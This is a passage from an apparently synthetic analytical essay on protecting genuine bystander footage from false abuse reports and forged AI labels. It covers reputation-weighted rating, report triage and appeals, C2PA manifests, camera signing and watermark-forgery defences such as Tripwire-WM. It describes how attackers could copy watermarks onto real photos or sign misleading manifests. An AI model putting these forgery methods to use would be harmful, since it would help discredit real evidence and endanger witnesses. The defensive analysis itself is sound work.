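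Detective's weakness, that a patient liar can earn trust, applies to any system that bases trust on past behavior. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) tested how much reputation helps against people who already have a good reputation. Its version of the formula multiplies *i<sub>n</sub>* by a weight for each rater, which rises when the rater's votes follow the quality of notes after allowing for viewpoint. On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard formula to reach the same accuracy.

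It also easily identified people who voted randomly, along party lines or always "helpful", giving them on average about half the weight of honest raters. The harder test used 100 groups of real raters with at least 50 ratings each, and added hostile votes from them against the other side's good notes. The weighted formula reduced the damage to the notes' scores by 39% with 40 raters per group but only 8% with ten. Reputation therefore helps least against a small group of established accounts, which is probably the easiest kind to assemble. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving recent behaviour more weight, so that an account couldn't rely on its old record.

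Weighting ratings can also put people at a disadvantage for being in the minority. In September 2022 X began to score contributors by whether their ratings matched the final result, and made the right to write notes depend on that score. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the months before and after. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial topics also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

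X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, so the new score may not explain everything. However, people who joined before the change moved further than newcomers did, which suggests they adapted to it. If a reporting system rewarded agreement in the same way, people might stop reporting abuse that the majority tends to excuse.

Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to consistent raters, meaning those whose votes are predictable after adjusting for viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method reduced the typical error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, though the average error fell by only 6%. Goyal and colleagues object that a predictable partisan can look reliable in any model that equates consistency with quality. The 28% reduction doesn't settle the disagreement, because predicting votes is a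 different task from resisting people who vote dishonestly.

New users present a similar dilemma. If a platform fully trusts their reports, an attacker can keep opening accounts to file false ones, but if it ignores them, someone who joins to report a threat against herself gets no help. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), people need six months of activity, a verified phone number and a clean record to rate notes on X. Someone who loses her clean record because of false reports therefore can't rate notes about later events.

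A fair compromise for reports is to give new accounts a ratio close to 1 but still let a single report trigger a review. A newcomer's report would then barely move a post up the queue, but a moderator would eventually read it.

### What reporters and victims need

Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, had 2,936 people in the United States report posts through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. A text box made people feel better able to express their objections, and showing the platform's guidelines made the process seem more transparent. Participants also asked to be told the outcome promptly and whether reviewers were politically neutral, and they wanted protection against people who use reports to remove acceptable posts.

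Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, and examined fears of retaliation among other concerns. The interviewees considered reporting essential but didn't understand how platforms handled their reports, and they worried about privacy. Revealing reporters' identities to uploaders would discourage some false reports, but it would also expose people who report violent neighbours or former partners. Platforms can tell uploaders which rule a report cited without naming the reporter.

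Telling reporters the outcome can also help attackers learn which accusations work. But attackers can already see whether a bystander's video has disappeared, so withholding the outcome mainly hurts honest reporters.

The strongest objection to all these checks is that they can delay help for real victims. Ranking reports by probability multiplied by harm would partly address this, much as Detective multiplies probability by the remaining audience. If a credible death threat is a hundred times as harmful as a spam post, a report with a 5% chance of being a threat should rank above one with a 92% chance of being spam.

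If platforms act fastest on the gravest accusations, attackers will make those accusations. Platforms should therefore speed up the review, not the punishment. A moderator can tell in seconds that footage of a street beating isn't an intimate image. When someone reports a picture that appears intimate, the platform can hide it immediately while it checks who sent the request, because a few more hours online could do lasting harm. For disputed footage of a public event, a warning screen protects sensitive viewers and keeps the evidence available.

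### Before a ban and after a removal

The evidence for the remaining defences comes from the incidents described earlier, not from experiments. A ban takes down everything an account has posted, so a person should first review the posts behind each strike, not just the number of strikes. It would also help if a second moderator had to confirm every strike without knowing the first one's decision. If the second repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the five wrongful strikes in the example of 250 clips would fall to two or three. This would take more staff time and expose more people to disturbing material. In the most serious cases, the platform can hide the reported post while it reviews the account.

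Platforms could estimate how often they remove permitted posts by having specialists recheck 1,000 randomly chosen removals each month. If 50 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. But if an attacker got 50 protest clips removed in a month with 100,000 other removals, the sample would probably contain none of them. The specialists therefore need a second sample of posts that attracted sudden bursts of reports.

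Limits on abusive reporters work best when they apply to groups as well as individuals, because a rule against frequent senders, like the EU's, can miss a crowd whose members each send one notice. If the same accounts repeatedly report the same targets and reviewers keep rejecting the complaints, the platform can give the whole group's reports less weight. This is less harsh than a ban for people who sincerely misjudged a violent video. A daily cap on reports would slow down scripts, but it could also stop a harassment victim from reporting 80 abusive replies, so the form should let her submit them in one report.

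Appeals have to be fast to be useful. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that a note attached to a post within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%, presumably because most people have already seen the post. If a genuine video loses its audience at a similar rate, most of that audience would be gone after the 48 to 72 hours that one TikTok creator waited for his appeals. Platforms could prioritize appeals for recent posts that show signs of coordinated reporting, and staff the queue on Friday nights. They shouldn't rank appeals by follower count, because a bystander who posts genuine evidence may have only forty followers.

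When an appeal succeeds, the platform should also cancel the strike, delete the fingerprint that blocks other copies, and stop the same complaint from removing the video again. It could show the restored video to followers as if it were new, since many would have missed it.

None of this is possible if the platform has destroyed the file. It should store removed material privately, with its caption, upload time and reports, for at least as long as the uploader can appeal. That is at least six months in the EU, but investigations of police violence or war crimes can take years, so the platform should keep footage of possible abuses longer. A stored copy would also help if a defendant later argued that a video was suspicious because the original was missing.

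Such an archive would be dangerous if it leaked, especially if it held intimate images. Platforms could delete those images after the appeal period unless the person shown wants them kept as evidence, and they should respect an uploader's choice to delete her own video because she is afraid. Investigators should need a court order to obtain a video, and the platform should withhold the uploader's identity unless the order specifically requires it, because the request may come from the same police force that appears in the video.

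## Provenance and labels that are harder to turn against real media

If someone has put a false AI mark on a copy of the bystander's video, careful review of reports doesn't help her, because the checks will give the wrong answer. Some proposed defences compare several signals, so that a forger has to fool more than one. Others change the watermark so that a copied one can be detected, or help phones and cameras sign what they record. Apart from signing, most of these defences are still proposals or laboratory prototypes.

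### Displaying only what a checker can confirm

In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues propose that companies combine three signals. An AI generator would attach a signed manifest to each picture, embed an invisible watermark containing an ID number, and compute a soft fingerprint. The company would store a copy of the manifest, and either the ID or the fingerprint would lead back to that copy if a platform stripped the original from the file.

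They list 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the three signals, allowing for attacks and technical errors. Only 20 justify high confidence, and these come down to two situations:

- The file carries a valid manifest that matches its contents (16 combinations).
- The file's own manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file exactly (4 combinations).

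Young and colleagues suggest that public tools display only high-confidence results. "High confidence" here means only that the file and the signer's statements haven't changed. Forensic experts could still see weaker results, such as a similar fingerprint, because they would treat each one as one clue among several.

This rule would protect a genuine picture against a forged watermark. If a forger copies the watermark ID from another picture onto a bystander's, the ID leads to a manifest that doesn't match the bystander's picture. The tool would then display no result, whereas a checker that reads only the watermark would report her picture as AI-generated.

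The trivial-edit attack, in which someone uses AI to change a patch of pavement in a real picture, needs a different defence because every provenance mark it leaves is accurate. Young and colleagues rely on the fuller display, which outlines the edited region and shows a thumbnail of the original beside it, rather than a bare "AI" label. If reposting has stripped the manifest and recompressed the picture, the stored manifest no longer matches exactly, and the tool displays nothing.

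Platforms still have to show viewers the region and the thumbnail. In the report's examples, LinkedIn displayed credentials automatically, while the labels on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube depended on the uploader's own declaration. Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download the whole manifest. They leave studies of how people understand such displays to later research, so the assumption that viewers will compare the two pictures is reasonable but untested.

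### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Under Microsoft's procedure, a checker that finds a valid manifest doesn't need to look for a watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that this can miss what it calls an "Integrity Clash", a file whose valid manifest presents it as human work while its watermark identifies it as AI-generated.

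Researchers generated 500 images with the public model Stable Diffusion XL and embedded Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They then signed the images with either an accurate manifest, which stated that AI had created the picture, or a misleading one, which named a photo editor and left out the field describing the picture's source. The C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose AI origin, so the misleading manifest's signature was valid and the researchers didn't have to break any encryption. When they submitted an image with this manifest to the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker, it displayed the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' homemade certificate.

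Their remedy is to read both signals and compare them. They tested this joint check on seven sets of 500 images:

- images with no watermark or manifest
- watermarked images with no manifest
- watermarked images with the honest manifest
- watermarked images with the misleading manifest
- three more sets with the misleading manifest, after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot

The check classified all 3,500 correctly. In the worst case, the detector read 90% of the watermark's bits, above the 75% it needed.

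The perfect score mainly shows that Pixel Seal survived this treatment, because the classification then follows from simple rules. All the images were also AI-generated, so the test included no real photograph and no forged watermark. Applying the rules of both proposals by hand suggests how they would treat real pictures:

| File | Joint check's category | What Microsoft's rule would display |
|---|---|---|
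| Real photograph, signed by the camera | Authenticated content | The camera's record |
| Real photograph, unsigned, with a forged AI watermark | Watermark as evidence of AI origin | Nothing |
| The same forged copy, later signed as a human edit | "Authenticated fake" | The later signer's record |
| Real photograph with a small AI edit, honestly recorded | "Verified synthetic" or "authenticated fake" | The edited region and original thumbnail |
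| AI picture with a misleading manifest | "Authenticated fake" | The misleading record |

The joint check catches the deceptive AI picture that Microsoft's rule would miss, but it fails real photographs with a forged watermark because it treats the watermark as correct. A newspaper could produce the third case by accident if it downloaded the attacker's copy and its editing software signed the file on export. Signing the original in the camera doesn't protect copies, because adding a watermark changes the pixels and invalidates the camera's signature.

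A safer check would look up the record behind a watermark before treating it as evidence, and would report conflicting evidence as conflicting. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that signing software inspect a picture for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. That would make it harder to pass off AI pictures as human work, but if the software trusted a forged watermark, it could add a signed statement of AI origin to a real photograph.

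### Watermarks that expose a forgery

A company could also design its watermark to reveal copying. Wang and colleagues designed Tripwire-WM to catch forgers who copy a marked picture's starting noise onto a real photograph.

The starting noise is a long list of random numbers, each with a sign (plus or minus) and a size. The watermarks on which Tripwire-WM builds use only the signs, so it hides a summary of the picture in the sizes:

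1. The generator makes a draft picture from the marked signs and random sizes.
2. A secret neural network summarises the draft's content in 128 bits.
3. The generator scrambles the summary, writes it into the sizes and makes the final picture from the result.

To write a bit, the generator either keeps a size *a* or swaps it for

$$\text{Flip}(a) = F^{-1}\big(1 - F(a)\big)$$

where *F*(*a*) is the share of sizes that are normally smaller than *a*. A size larger than 90% of the others becomes one larger than only 10%. The swapped sizes are distributed exactly like the original ones, so the summary leaves no statistical trace.

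A forger who copies the noise onto a real photograph also copies the summary. If the marked picture showed a cat and the photograph shows two police officers, the summary doesn't match the content, so the company's checker reports a forgery. This is more useful to the bystander than a finding of "no watermark", because it is evidence that somebody tampered with the copy. The noise also contains a serial number, so the company can identify which of its pictures the forger used.

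In the tests where ordinary checkers accepted nearly every photograph with a copied watermark, Tripwire-WM accepted none and flagged at least 98% as forged. With only 100 photographs in each setting, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 3%. Tripwire-WM raised false alarms on at most 1% of the company's own pictures, even when they had been blurred or compressed. Its main drawback is that generating each picture takes twice as long.

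The paper's mathematical proof shows only that nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, provided that the underlying watermark already has this property. The proof doesn't cover the ability to catch forgers, which rests on experiments and on keeping the neural network secret. When the researchers gave a forger that network, up to 83% of the forgeries passed. A forger who had to guess one of its components got at most 9% past the checker. The researchers also assume that forgers can't query the checker, which would be hard to guarantee for a tool open to the public.

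The summary is also coarse. It can distinguish a dog from a cat, but not one dog from another. When forgers used copied noise to generate new pictures in a test, the checker accepted 4% of them when the old and new prompts had little in common and about 25% when the prompts were most alike. Someone who wants to discredit the bystander could ask the generator for a picture of two officers beating a man, then copy its mark onto a frame of her video. The summary might match, and the checker would then attribute the real frame to the company's generator. Wang and colleagues didn't test marks copied from a deliberately similar picture.

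An older defence uses several secret keys. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, propose that a company mark each output with one key chosen at random and later test for all of them. The checker accepts the mark only if it detects exactly one key. A forger who learns the mark from many outputs tends to pick up traces of several keys, and finding two or more is evidence of forgery. If there are *r* keys and the forgery triggers each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes is

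$$P = r\,(1-p)^{r-1}\,p$$

The forger's chance of success peaks when *p* is 1/*r*, and collecting more marked outputs cannot raise it above that peak. This limit is high, at 42% with four keys and above 36% however many keys the company adds. The defense did much better in experiments. With four keys, the success rate of forged text fell from as much as 87% to as little as 1%. In a small test with images and the Tree-Ring watermark, it fell from 100% to 2%.

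The limit applies to each attempt, so a forger who can use a public checker could keep trying. At a 42% chance per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 93% of the time. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) therefore requires companies that adopt this defence to deny forgers access to the detector. It also warns that a forger may still be able to sort the outputs by key even if the key labels are secret. Wang and colleagues point out that a forger who copies the mark from a single picture copies only one key and passes the test. Random keys therefore offer little protection against single-picture attacks, which are the easiest to prepare.

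Neither defence is ready to protect people from a forged SynthID mark. Tripwire-WM works only with watermarks in the starting noise, and Nemecek and colleagues classify SynthID as a watermark added to a finished picture.

### Signing inside the camera

Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support a high-confidence result, because its owner controls the software and may be able to make the device sign something it didn't record, even without extracting the signing key. They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that hold the key and assemble the manifest.

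The path from the sensor to the enclave needs protection too. Nikon's Z6III signed a picture that another camera had taken, even though its key hadn't leaked. The researchers consider phones easier to secure than computers because Android and iOS can detect whether an owner has bypassed the system's restrictions.

C2PA now certifies products at one of two assurance levels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a higher level means greater confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the signing key, while Level 1 suits software such as editing tools, according to *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* from the certificate seller SSL.com. Google reports that the Pixel 10's camera app reached Level 2.

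A Level 2 rating doesn't guarantee that every detail in the manifest is accurate. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature. Viewers may not see the level at all, because nobody has yet written guidance on how to display it, according to Young and colleagues. If platforms do display it, a lawyer for the officers could present Level 1 as a reason to doubt the bystander's video, although the level rates her app's security, not her honesty.

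Even with better hardware, manufacturers need to be able to revoke certificates, because they may still discover a flaw or a stolen key. Validators should check for revocation by default and distinguish a withdrawn certificate from an altered file, so that honest Nikon customers aren't mistaken for forgers. Reliable time stamps could also limit the harm to genuine photos, since a validator could reject signatures made after a theft and still accept earlier ones.

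Google (2025) describes a clock in the Pixel 10 that runs in a part of the phone the user can't control. It signs the time even when the phone is offline, so a picture can remain verifiable after its certificate expires. The clock keeps trusted time offline only while the phone stays on, so a witness whose battery runs out during an internet shutdown may be unable to get a trusted time stamp until she can reconnect.

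Most files have no credential, so how checkers treat them matters more than how secure any camera is. Microsoft's scheme labels a file with no signals "indeterminate", which is not evidence that it is fake. Young and colleagues suggest that if unsigned files attract more suspicion, checkers may need to state that they can't determine a file's origin, particularly for recordings of human rights abuses. It would also help to tell viewers that most genuine recordings have no credential. Viewers could still draw their own conclusions, but an attacker would have less to quote as evidence that a recording is fake.

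### Evidence from people at risk

Some of the people who most need to prove where a recording came from can't safely be identified. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs that people in Iran sent to WITNESS during the crackdown of January 2026. The photographs showed only blood on a pavement in Shiraz, because raising the phone higher risked attracting attention. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Such pictures contain little that an investigator could match to a place. A signed time and location would therefore be valuable, but could also lead the authorities to the photographer.

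Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses record and encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it. Encryption helps if a guard looks through the phone's photo gallery, though having such an app may arouse suspicion. They also recommend messaging apps that can pass files directly between devices when a government cuts the network.

Independent archives can preserve a recording even if a server is attacked or a platform removes it. The Syrian Archive of war crimes, for example, keeps copies in several places. If the bystander had sent her original file to an archive on the night of the beating, false reports could still have led the platform to remove her post, but they couldn't have destroyed the recording. The archive's dated copy would also have shown that her video existed before anyone published an AI-redrawn version. Courts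 and journalists would have to trust the archive's records, and the archive would have to protect the names of its sources.

Cryptography may reduce the conflict between proving that a picture is genuine and keeping its source anonymous. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* notes that a signer's identity can expose creators to retaliation, coercion or tracking. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares several solutions. A witness could sign under a pseudonym, but no outside authority would vouch for it, and anyone could link all the pictures that carried it. A new certificate for every picture would prevent this, though Paquin thinks witnesses' devices would have trouble managing so many. Google says its system for the Pixel 10 already prevents anyone from linking pictures to one another or to the person who took them.

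Paquin's other approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. The device signs the picture in the usual way, and software then makes an anonymised copy. The proof attached to the copy shows that nobody has changed the picture and that the signer's certificate was valid, but doesn't reveal which certificate it was. A witness could publish that copy and leave the signed original with a lawyer or an archive. Paquin has built a prototype, and the programme of the security conference NorthSec (2026) describes it as a way for whistleblowers to share verifiable media.

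Hiding the certificate makes revocation harder, however. A validator that can't read a certificate's serial number can't check it against a list of revoked certificates, so the proof would also have to show that the certificate isn't on the list. Anonymous signing also can't hide what the picture reveals. If only one flat overlooks the street, the police can work out who filmed them. A court may still want the person who made the recording to testify.

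### State attackers and silent checkers

Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as nation states, to be able to undermine even the best available manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. According to Biometric Update, Young thinks no method can prevent every attack or stop certain platforms from removing provenance signals. This is a serious objection where a government has reason to discredit the evidence, as in Iran.

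An attacker who wants to cast doubt on a genuine recording can strip the manifest from a copy, which leaves viewers with no result. Making the signed original fail is much harder, because it would require a flaw in the validator or help from whoever issued the certificate. A government might be able to get that help by putting pressure on a certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. It could also apply with its own authority, since the list is open to any organisation that runs one and meets C2PA's requirements. It could then sign a copy of the real recording as AI-generated.

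Young and colleagues suggest that photographers store their manifests in a shared database, so that anyone could recover the original record and see when the camera signed it. The false copy would then have a later date. That would help the bystander only if her phone signed the video and the database was beyond the government's reach.

The objection is weaker against less powerful attackers. A friend of the officers probably can't corrupt a certificate authority, and he may give up if a forged mark produces no public result. Layers that fail against a state can still stop him, as long as people don't treat them as proof when a state is involved.

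Young and colleagues accept that a checker that displays only high-confidence results will currently show no result for most files. Their rule would also hide some correct results. A SynthID check exposed the hoax photograph of Mitch McConnell, but reposted copies would no longer match a stored manifest exactly, so a tool that followed Microsoft's rule wouldn't have shown the public that AI had made the picture.

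Journalists and forensic experts could still have seen the watermark, which would probably have been enough for a picture of a famous senator. A fake of an unknown person might never reach an expert. The bystander would face a similar problem, since a tool that displays nothing can't lead people to accuse her falsely, but it can't help her either.

Checkers could reduce this problem by showing the picture a watermark belongs to. Viewers could then see that the mark on the McConnell photograph led to a stored thumbnail of the same fake, and that a mark copied onto the bystander's video led to an unrelated picture, such as one of a cat. Each picture would need its own ID, and the thumbnail might expose another user's private image, so a trained reviewer may have to make the comparison. The method would also fail if a forger first generated a picture of the same beating and copied the mark from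 that.
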